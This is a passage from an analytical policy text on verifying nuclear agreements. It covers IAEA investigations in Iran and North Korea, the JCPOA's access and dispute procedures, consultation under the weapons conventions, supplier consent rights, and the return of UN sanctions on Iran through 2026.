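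IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and verified the freeze with seals and cameras until the end of 2002. But they had no right to search the rest of the country, and North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from Khan's network. An American team visited one suspected underground site, at Kumchang-ri, after separate negotiations.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme and said it had admitted this. North Korea denied having admitted it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. How far the enrichment work had progressed by 2002 remains unclear.

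The freeze was still worth having, because North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. But while inspectors could report that it was keeping the freeze at Yongbyon, they could not tell from this whether it had stopped trying to build a bomb.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, eventually at four locations. Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a site the agency called "Marivan" in 2020. According to the IAEA (2025), the inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran had cleared the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, so extensively that sampling was no longer worthwhile.

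Access to Varamin and Marivan took far longer than the protocol's 24 hours. The agency asked for it in January 2020 and Iran refused. The board called for prompt access in June, but inspectors did not reach the first site until late August and the second until September. They still found uranium traces after the delay of seven or eight months.

Iran then gave a possible explanation for the material at one of the three places, and in May 2023 the agency said the matter was no longer outstanding. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium at the other two, and accused the agency of relying on false Israeli documents. Laboratory results alone could not settle whether saboteurs had planted the uranium, because they do not show who left a particle. The agency asked for technically credible explanations and reported that Iran did not provide them.

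By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). It also concluded that Iran had stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Iran insisted that it had declared everything it was required to.

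In 2022 inspectors measured uranium from a Tehran laboratory, some of it metal, and the amount differed from what Iran had declared. Iran submitted corrected figures in February 2024 that seemed to settle the matter, but it withdrew them in October. The corrected figures also implied that Iran had under-reported the laboratory's uranium in its 2003–2004 declaration. An American ambassador asked whether some uranium metal was still missing and what Iran had used it for.

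On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. The finding was based on Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation, and the board did not find that Iran was then building a weapon. The board noted in its resolution (IAEA, 2025) that without credible answers from Iran, the agency could not determine what had become of the undeclared material.

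Inspectors reconstructed a good deal of a programme that Iran had hidden and partly demolished. But this took about six years from their first questions, and much of the work they uncovered had ended about twenty years earlier. Their methods were much better at showing that Iran's past declarations were incomplete than at warning of new work.

A state that can read the inspectors' files may also learn which questions they will ask and which places to clean first. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) says that Iran had obtained a confidential safeguards report.

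### The 24-day procedure

The JCPOA's negotiators had tried to prevent such long delays. Section Q of the agreement's first annex added deadlines to the access rights in the Additional Protocol. It applied to undeclared locations, including military ones, where the IAEA suspected nuclear material or activities that broke the agreement. The UN Security Council endorsed the section with the rest of the text.

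| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the clock starts | The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran for clarification. There is no time limit. |
| Day 0 | If the answer does not resolve the concern, the IAEA requests access in writing. |
| Days 1–14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. |
| Days 15–21 | If they fail, the Joint Commission of parties to the agreement consults and can advise on what Iran must do. Five of its eight members are enough. |
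| Days 22–24 | Iran carries out the measures. |
| After day 24 | If Iran still refuses, another party can begin a dispute that may end with the return of UN sanctions. |

The commission had to meet within three days of a request for such consultations, according to *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, from the European Union's diplomatic service. The Western members (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union) had five votes between them, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

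NIAC, an Iranian-American group that backed the agreement, argued that no other international instrument gave the IAEA a similar procedure for forcing access to suspicious sites. Under the Additional Protocol alone, Iran could have argued over access indefinitely.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* argues that the final text fell well short of the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that experts from both American parties had wanted. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* adds the later dispute stages to the 24 days and notes that Iran could also use up time during the clarification step, for example by questioning the source of the inspectors' intelligence. The critics are right about how long Iran could delay inspections, but the other governments would already have learned a great deal from a refusal after day 24.

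The two camps also disagreed about what the commission could order. NIAC called its decision binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the commission would only "advise" on the necessary means, which suggested that the other governments would not decide on their own what Iran had to do. But under the same text Iran would then carry out those means within three days, so NIAC's reading seems more natural.

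Whether 24 days was fast enough depended on what Iran was hiding. Removing every trace of uranium from a building is difficult. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Computers and explosive-test equipment that have never been near uranium are much easier to remove and may leave nothing a swipe can detect.

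The risk of a 24-day delay also depended on Iran's stockpile. The delay was tolerable in 2015, when a secret plant would have had to start from natural uranium, but it became much riskier once Iran had uranium enriched to 60 per cent to feed such a plant.

The procedure also depended on someone being willing to use it. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, pointed out that only the IAEA could start it and that the agency, Iran or the other governments could each derail it. The agency made its 2020 requests under the Additional Protocol, and there is no public record of anyone taking them through Section Q. By then the United States had left the agreement, which reduced the Western votes to four when five were needed.

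### Weapons work without nuclear material

All these IAEA powers are easiest to use where there is nuclear material to find. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". The following year he told the board that the agency's legal authority to pursue possible weapons work was limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material".

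The agency does not strictly need to show such a link before it requests access. But member states disagree about how far its rights extend where there may be no nuclear material, and the Congressional Research Service expects the board to approve a special inspection more readily when the link is close. The agency would therefore have difficulty getting access to an explosives laboratory that tests its designs with a harmless substitute metal, even if the laboratory is doing some of the most important work on a bomb.

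Missiles and military planning are even further outside the agency's work. The Security Council can give inspectors a wider mandate in a particular country, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 war, when UN inspectors also searched for missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had just lost that war, and few governments would accept such inspections without a similar defeat.

Levite and Dalton also see a risk that a state close to a weapon could use the IAEA's reports to make its position look more legitimate. The agency can confirm how much fissile material the state has and that it is following the safeguards rules, but it has no means of checking what the material is for. The director general can comment on the wider context in a personal capacity, as Rafael Grossi has done on Iran, but such comments cannot replace the inspection of a warhead laboratory.

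Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, proposed a way to analyse a whole programme, including the parts that safeguards do not cover. The IAEA already asks whether a declaration is correct and complete. Their "5Cs" add three questions:

- **Compatibility:** do the scale, order and economics of each activity fit its stated peaceful purpose?
- **Cohesion:** do separate activities fit together as a known route to a nuclear weapon?
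- **Consistency:** does the programme have the usual features of a civil one, such as proper arrangements for safety, security and liability?

The approach also treats missing activities as evidence. If a country enriches large amounts of uranium but has no reactor to use it, inspectors need to ask what the uranium is for, which they cannot learn by weighing it. The approach also helps distinguish between countries with similar material. Japan's plutonium stock looks too large for its present reactor needs, but its programme does better on cohesion and consistency. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent failed the compatibility test, and inspectors had also found signs of past weapons-related work.

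This framework is more systematic than the State Department's 2005 argument that Iran's overall conduct revealed its purpose, but it relies on the same kind of inference. Dalton and colleagues concede that a single indicator is rarely conclusive, and they deliberately leave open what governments should do with the results. They tested the framework on both historical and current cases, and telling signs are easier to pick out when the outcome is already known. They also want the general principles to be public so that governments will accept them as fair, but publishing them would help a determined state arrange its programme around them.

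The cohesion test has the most serious weakness, because it requires information about warhead and missile work that the IAEA has no routine right to collect. Much of it would have to come from national intelligence services, whose governments may already have taken sides. The 5Cs could still help an analyst explain why a programme looks suspicious and which questions its government should answer, but they would not have shown the visitors to Dimona what was underground.

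## Consultation when a doubt arises

The evidence that makes one government doubt another's promise often has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. A tunnel under a mountain could be a reactor hall or a food store. Enriched uranium above an agreed limit could be a secret reserve or residue left in the pipes. Inspectors can measure the uranium, but they cannot change the limit, and they may have no right to enter the tunnel. Governments can change the limit or arrange access through consultation, in which one party asks another for an explanation and they try to agree on what to do. They can allow a single visit that no treaty provides for, or decide what an unclear clause covers, without a formal accusation.

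Consultation usually starts with a private query and a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, officials and technical experts meet, and they may agree on a visit. If the doubt remains, the government that raised it can refer the matter to a higher body, such as the UN Security Council.

Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to use these channels early and, where possible, in confidence, because governments tend to become less flexible once a dispute is public. Their example is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations, and Mayhew and colleagues largely blame the parties' failure to make full use of its commission. The commission was indeed inactive from 2003 until 2016, two years after the United States publicly accused Russia of testing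 a banned missile. But American officials had first raised the missile privately in 2013, and Russia had denied that there was a problem. Confidential talks are more likely to help when the accused government wants to keep the agreement.

### Consultation under the weapons conventions

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a timetable for these steps. A member with a doubt can question another member directly, and that member must answer within ten days. The questioner can also go through the 41-member Executive Council, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the council can have experts from the convention's staff examine the matter. If the doubt remains unresolved after 60 days, the questioner can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection without taking any of these steps first.

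The timetable guarantees an answer, but not an informative one. In October 2021, 45 members asked Russia about the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own, and the 45 governments did not accept this as an explanation.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so consultation under its Article V is the main way to pursue a doubt short of a complaint to the Security Council. Cuba was the first member to request a formal meeting. On 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a small American aircraft release a mist over Cuba. The aircraft was a crop-duster that the State Department was sending to Colombia to use against drug crops. In December, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages potatoes and many other crops, in Matanzas province. Cuba accused the United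 States of spreading it. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft visible to the airliner.

Cuba asked for a meeting at the end of June 1997, and members met in Geneva on 25 August, within the 60 days they had agreed on in 1991. Both governments presented their evidence, and other members had another month to comment in writing. Most that commented saw no link between the flight and the insects. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

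The meeting could hardly have done better with the evidence it had. Nobody had sampled the mist, and the insect had been spreading through the Caribbean since the 1980s, so it could have reached Cuba without being deliberately released. The procedure gave Cuba a hearing, and Cuba did not take the complaint to the Security Council. Russia requested the second formal meeting in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Members again failed to agree on a conclusion, and Russia then went to the Security Council, which rejected its proposal for an investigation.

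### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil began to consult each other long before they had a treaty. In 1983 Argentina privately told Brazil's president about its secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu before announcing it. Brazil did the same before announcing its own enrichment work in September 1987. The two presidents had begun visiting each other's plants that July, when Brazil's José Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu. When the two governments created their joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991, each already knew where the other's most sensitive plants were.

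ABACC's commission has two members from each country, so neither side can outvote the other. If the inspectors find a discrepancy, the commission asks the government concerned to correct it. If one government commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement after notifying the UN and the Organization of American States. No such breach is publicly known.

Brazil's sharpest dispute over access was with the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. The IAEA objected that the panels hid too much. After months of talks, Brazil kept the machines covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves around them. Inspectors could then follow the uranium through the plant without seeing how the centrifuges worked. Brazil had not hidden the plant itself, so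 the two sides only had to agree on what inspectors needed to see.

### The Joint Commission and the limits on Iran

The JCPOA's Joint Commission had a wider role, because it also administered the agreement. *Annex IV*, the commission's founding text, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required members to meet every three months. They also had to meet within a week if any member asked, or within three days if the matter was urgent. Decisions on access to suspected sites needed five votes, but nearly all others required consensus, so any member, including Iran, could block them. The commission's work was confidential unless its members decided otherwise.

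Iran needed the commission's approval for activities that the agreement restricted but did not ban, such as moving a new type of centrifuge to the prototype stage. A working group also reviewed sales to Iran of listed nuclear and dual-use equipment, so governments could ask about a purchase before the equipment arrived, when refusing was still easy. Members had 20 working days to respond, with a possible extension to 30. If nobody objected in that time, the group recommended that the Security Council approve the sale. The seller's government could then check how Iran was using dual-use items.

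The commission's first important decisions came on 14 January 2016, two days before the limits took effect. The agreement barred Iran from operating hot cells larger than six cubic metres without approval. Hot cells are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material, including used fuel from which someone might separate plutonium. Iran asked to keep 19 larger ones, the three largest of which were about 47 cubic metres each. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) approved them for stated purposes, mostly making medical and industrial isotopes, as long as the IAEA kept verifying how Iran used them.

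A separate Joint Commission decision dealt with heavy water, which some reactors need in order to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. Iran had to send anything above 130 tonnes abroad, where it would stay under IAEA verification until Iran found a buyer.

Another problem was uranium stuck in the equipment of a plant that had turned enriched gas into oxide powder, because it counted towards Iran's 300 kg limit. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) let Iran flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, until what came out was no more enriched than natural uranium. The stuck uranium did not count towards the limit during the flushing, for up to 120 days. Whatever remained in the equipment afterwards would not count either, provided that for 15 years from January 2016 Iran built no plant that could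 recover it.

Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, argued that such decisions were weakening the agreement in secret. They cited an unnamed senior official who said some Iranian facilities would not have complied on time without the exemptions. They warned that Iran could misuse the hot cells to separate small amounts of plutonium and that the heavy water it stored in Oman remained under its control. They also thought Iran had learned that it could approach a limit and then threaten to exceed it unless the commission granted an exemption.

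The objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. The agreement expressly allowed the commission to approve large hot cells but had no similar clause for uranium stuck in equipment. Albright and Stricker estimated that there was roughly 100 to 200 kg of this uranium. If Iran had recovered all of it at 3.67 per cent enrichment, it would have saved about 470 to 950 separative work units. The 5,060 centrifuges it was allowed to use would have needed five to ten weeks to do that work, which is about a tenth to a fifth of a one-year breakout time. But Iran would first have had to extract the uranium and turn it back into gas, and the flushing was meant to make this harder. The Institute for Science and International Security doubted in its *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* that the two kinds of uranium would mix completely, so some of the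 enriched material might still be recoverable.

The criticism of secrecy is harder to answer. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that Iran and the other governments published the earlier decisions in December 2016, hoping to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating. Confidentiality may help governments discuss a doubt frankly, but once they change how a limit works, outsiders need to know the new rule to judge whether a state is keeping it.

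The commission was much less successful at handling an open breach. A member that thought another was not keeping its commitments could start a dispute, which might pass through foreign ministers and an advisory board. This stage could take up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), from an organisation that follows the council's work. The complainant could then go to the Security Council.

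France, Germany and Britain started a dispute on 14 January 2020, after Iran had exceeded one limit after another. Ten days later Josep Borrell, the EU foreign policy chief and coordinator of the commission, announced that the parties had agreed to take more time. Emmott (2020), in *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N*, reported that the extension was indefinite because a strict deadline would have obliged the Europeans to take the matter to the Security Council. EEAS's *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)* records expert talks, ministerial meetings and long negotiations in 2021 and 2022 to bring the United States back into the agreement. In October 2023 Borrell said the dispute was still unresolved.

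By 2025 the parties could not agree on whether the dispute had started. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the commission had never met to consider the European complaint, so the procedure had not begun. The Iranian Foreign Ministry said Iran had started a dispute of its own in May 2018, after the American withdrawal. In response to such claims, the E3 (2025) said the participants had recognised only one Iranian complaint, from July 2020. A clear public record of when each complaint began and what answer it received would have been useful, because each side wanted to show that it had followed the rules before taking its next step.

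| Procedure | Who takes part | How they decide | Deadlines | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA Joint Commission | Iran, six other states and the European Union; the United States left in 2018 | Consensus; five votes on access | A meeting within a week, or three days if urgent; up to 35 days for a dispute, unless extended | Settled several questions about limits; did not resolve the 2020 complaint |
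| ABACC | Two commissioners from each country | Neither side can outvote the other | Regular contact through routine inspections | No publicly known serious breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article V | All members | Consensus | A formal meeting within 60 days of a request | Two formal meetings, neither with an agreed finding |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | The two governments, then the Executive Council | Two-thirds of the council on matters of substance | Ten days for an answer; a special session possible after 60 | Few public uses; Russia's 2021 reply did not satisfy the governments that had asked |

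### Kumchang-ri: buying a look inside a mountain

In 1998 the United States had no standing body through which to question North Korea about a suspicious site, so it had to negotiate access from scratch. On 17 August the *New York Times* reported that American satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside. According to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*, which quotes the report, intelligence analysts believed that North Korea meant to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant there. This would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme.

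The site, near the village of Kumchang-ri, was about 40 km north-west of the Yongbyon nuclear centre. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says analysts had noticed the large amount of excavated soil, along with dams and a pipeline that might have supplied cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports a much stronger claim by a South Korean opposition politician, that North Korea would soon be able to produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

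North Korea denied that the site was nuclear. Its officials at first said they stored food there, and they wanted $300 million to let Americans in. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that an American delegation spent two days in Pyongyang in November without getting access on acceptable terms. Congress had made $35 million for North Korea's fuel oil depend on the president certifying that the country was doing no nuclear work outside the 1994 agreement. Unresolved doubts about the tunnel could therefore have ended the freeze at Yongbyon.

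The two governments reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after a fourth round of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, North Korea would invite an American team in May and allow further visits, and the United States would support a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes. American officials insisted that they were not paying for access and that food aid was a separate, humanitarian matter. Some press reports mentioned a confidential promise of 500,000 tonnes of food. NTI says that North Korea received 600,000 tonnes after the visit, worth about the $300 million it had originally demanded. This doesn't prove a secret bargain, since the United States had pledged 500,000 tonnes the year before, but North Korea could reasonably conclude that being suspected could bring it benefits.

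Fourteen Americans reached the site on 20 May and stayed until the evening of the 22nd. They could conduct the visit "in the manner the US deemed necessary", according to the State Department report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times by routes they chose. They found a large, empty set of tunnels, almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

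The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant and did not violate the agreement. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, although North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

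Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and suggested that North Korea had removed equipment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports State Department spokesman James Rubin's reply that construction had not reached the stage where such equipment would be expected. His reply is persuasive because North Korea could have trucked machinery away but could not have turned a finished reactor hall back into bare rock. The nine months between the newspaper report and the visit therefore did little harm to the evidence. Nobody established what the tunnels were for, and the visit did not address the enrichment work that North Korea was pursuing elsewhere. But it corrected a mistaken American suspicion that could have brought down the Agreed Framework.

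### Asking the supplier first

Some states have to consult the United States before they enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. American law requires countries that buy American reactors or fuel to sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement gives the United States a right of consent over enrichment and reprocessing of material it supplied and of used fuel from American-supplied reactors. The right does not legally cover uranium from elsewhere that never passes through American equipment, but an ally that enriched such uranium against American wishes would risk its other cooperation with the United States.

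Japan had almost finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when, in April 1977, President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States and sought to discourage it abroad. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel only if both governments determined that safeguards would be effective. Experts from the two countries spent part of the summer studying alternatives, including ways to run the plant without producing pure plutonium.

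In September they agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of used fuel over two years. Japan would delay a plant for converting the plutonium to oxide and would help test better safeguards equipment. That much fuel could still yield several hundred kilograms of plutonium, or dozens of significant quantities, so the limit did little to keep Japan away from bomb material. It mainly allowed Carter to preserve his policy while Japan started its plant. Washington extended the permission repeatedly and replaced it in 1988 with advance consent for a whole reprocessing programme, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. Tokai's operators were later unable to account for 59 kg of plutonium, which makes the 1977 judgment about safeguards look optimistic.

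South Korea wanted similar treatment when it renegotiated its own agreement. The 2015 text, which runs for 20 years, allows it to carry out early steps of pyroprocessing, a method of recycling used fuel at high temperature, in specified facilities. The text does not give general consent to reprocess or enrich, but it created a standing forum for requests, the High-Level Bilateral Commission, led by South Korea's vice foreign minister and the American deputy energy secretary. After consulting there, the two governments may agree in writing to let South Korea enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20 per cent. The United States has no deadline for answering a request.

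In November 2025 the United States and South Korea announced that the United States supported a "process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to their existing agreement and American law. The United States also approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. This was a large change in the American position, but the announcement did not itself give consent to enrichment or reprocessing, and South Korea still lacked permission equivalent to Japan's when Levite and Dalton wrote in 2026.

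Saudi leaders have refused a stricter condition that would require them to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates promised in its 2009 agreement with Washington not to enrich or reprocess, and American officials have often held this up as the model for the region. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation, without saying whether Saudi Arabia could enrich. If Washington gives a neighbour better terms, the Emirates may ask to reopen their own.

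An American refusal matters less to a country that can buy reactors from Russia or China on easier terms. This gives the United States a reason to keep talking, and perhaps to accept conditions it once rejected. A consent right still has an advantage over a complaint after the fact, because the plant stays unbuilt or idle while the supplier hesitates.

### Who gains from the delay

Critics of consultation say that it gives a violator time, and Iran's case supports them. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was about five times the JCPOA limit in early 2020 and, according to the E3, more than 40 times the limit by May 2025. The dispute procedure did not require Iran to stop the disputed work while the parties talked.

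But the Europeans also chose to wait rather than press their complaint in 2020, because pressing it would probably have brought back UN sanctions and ended an agreement they hoped to save. A shorter procedure would not have changed that preference. Washington had been similarly reluctant to cut off aid to Pakistan in the 1980s, even though it already had the evidence it needed.

How much harm a delay does also depends on what the other state can do in the meantime. Thirty-five days of talks would have used up about a tenth of the one-year breakout time that the JCPOA was meant to secure. Once Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent, breakout with the permitted centrifuges would have taken about nine days. A procedure that was reasonably quick in 2016 had become far too slow, unless Iran first agreed to stop enriching during the talks.

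## Judging compliance and responding in time

When consultation does not settle a doubt, someone has to decide whether the state has broken its promise and how to respond. For nuclear promises, the IAEA's staff, its Board of Governors, the UN Security Council and individual governments all take part. Iran's case has involved all of them since 2018.

### Who decides, and what they can find

The IAEA's staff, called the secretariat, inspect and report. Rafael Grossi, the director general, says their reports reflect "technical facts, not political judgments", according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*. The 35 governments on the board then vote on whether those facts amount to non-compliance. If they do, the agency's statute requires the board to tell the Security Council but sets no deadline. The council can order a state to act and impose sanctions, unless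 one of its five permanent members vetoes this.

Governments can also judge compliance for themselves. In 2017 the Trump administration twice certified to Congress that Iran was complying with the JCPOA. That October it refused to certify again, although inspectors had reported no new breach, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up.

Inspectors' work can lead to three different findings, which politicians often confuse:

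| Finding | Basis | Example from Iran | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance confirmed | Inspectors had access, and their measurements matched the promise | Reports on the JCPOA's main limits, 2016 to early 2019 | Work at undeclared places; what the state will do next |
| Violation found | Evidence that the state broke a particular obligation | The board's finding of June 2025 | Whether the state is building a weapon |
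| Unable to verify | Too little access or information to conclude either way | Reports on the bombed sites since June 2025 | Whether any material is missing |

The IAEA's May 2025 report contained clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but no evidence of a current illicit programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. More than one finding can apply at once, because a state that refuses inspections breaks its safeguards agreement and also prevents inspectors from learning whether it has diverted nuclear material. The standard agreement lets the IAEA's board go to the Security Council solely because inspectors can't verify that nothing was diverted, so a state can't avoid judgment by keeping them out.

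### Iran keeps the limits, then exceeds them

For more than three years after the JCPOA's limits took effect, the IAEA's quarterly reports showed that Iran was keeping to the main ones, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected mainly to the agreement's end dates and to what it left out, such as missiles.

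Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while the European governments tried, with little success, to preserve its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile cap and then the enrichment cap. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and to 60 per cent that April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

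Monitoring also declined in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage. That September, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke at the board after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The Jerusalem Post reports that by November Grossi was complaining that Iran had broken this agreement by keeping inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran later withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. They were still barred in June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024).

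The board did respond, but mostly with resolutions that did Iran little harm. A later resolution from the IAEA (2025) lists five of them, from June 2020 to November 2024, that told Iran it was essential and urgent to cooperate. Iran responded to several by reducing inspectors' access or producing more enriched uranium. It removed 27 monitoring cameras after the June 2022 resolution and began enriching to 60 per cent at Fordow after the November 2022 one. After the November 2024 resolution, it announced a fourfold increase in its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

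The finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. DW reports that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Israel attacked the next day, 13 June, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Grossi rejected this and told reporters that no one could believe an agency report would trigger military action (The National (2025)). The timing does not show that the board's vote caused Israel's attack, since an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the war.

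The Europeans could still restore UN sanctions through a mechanism known as snapback, which was due to expire that October. Under Resolution 2231, a party to the JCPOA could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the older sanctions returned automatically, with no vote for Russia or China to veto. Britain, France or the United States could therefore ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing the resolution.

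The United States had tried this in August 2020, but most of the council held that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany were still in the agreement when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered a delay if Iran returned to talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its uranium.

On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. It covered every facility in Iran, and Grossi said it provided for reports on the bombed sites and the material there (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). But it set no date for visiting those sites, and the Europeans did not think it was enough. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions came back at the end of the month.

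In the Western view, six earlier resolutions are therefore in force again, and they require Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether. According to a United Nations transcript, China told the council in June 2026 that members had never agreed that the Europeans were entitled to use snapback, and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. Snapback prevented China and Russia from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions.

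On 20 November 2025 the IAEA board told Iran to account for its uranium. Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### War, a memorandum and a referral in 2026

For a few months inspectors still had partial access. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the strikes, except a power plant under construction (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). They had seen none of the bombed sites. Iran had written to the agency on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it faced threats and attacks.

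American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February without reaching a deal. Araghchi later suggested that Iran had offered in these talks to dilute its most enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran. A ceasefire began in April, but inspections did not resume until early June, at the Bushehr power station, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026).

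*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the main terms of the memorandum of understanding that Trump and the Iranian president signed on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to "procure or develop" nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end all its sanctions and support ending the UN's. The two governments had 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate everything else, including enrichment.

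Dilution would have been a substantial step. Mixing 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67 per cent would have left Iran with about 8.8 tonnes. Producing one significant quantity from that would have taken about 1,920 separative work units, 15 times the 126 needed from the undiluted uranium.

Within a week the parties were arguing about what they had signed. Grossi said that supervising the dilution obviously required inspections. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, replied that inspections would come only with a final agreement and an end to sanctions (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*). The memorandum gave inspectors a task but did not specify when they could begin. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the deal was announced, when the United States blamed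 Iran for drone attacks on ships and struck back. By September the talks had stalled.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, by 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four Western sponsors said the board had put off this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran further chances (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

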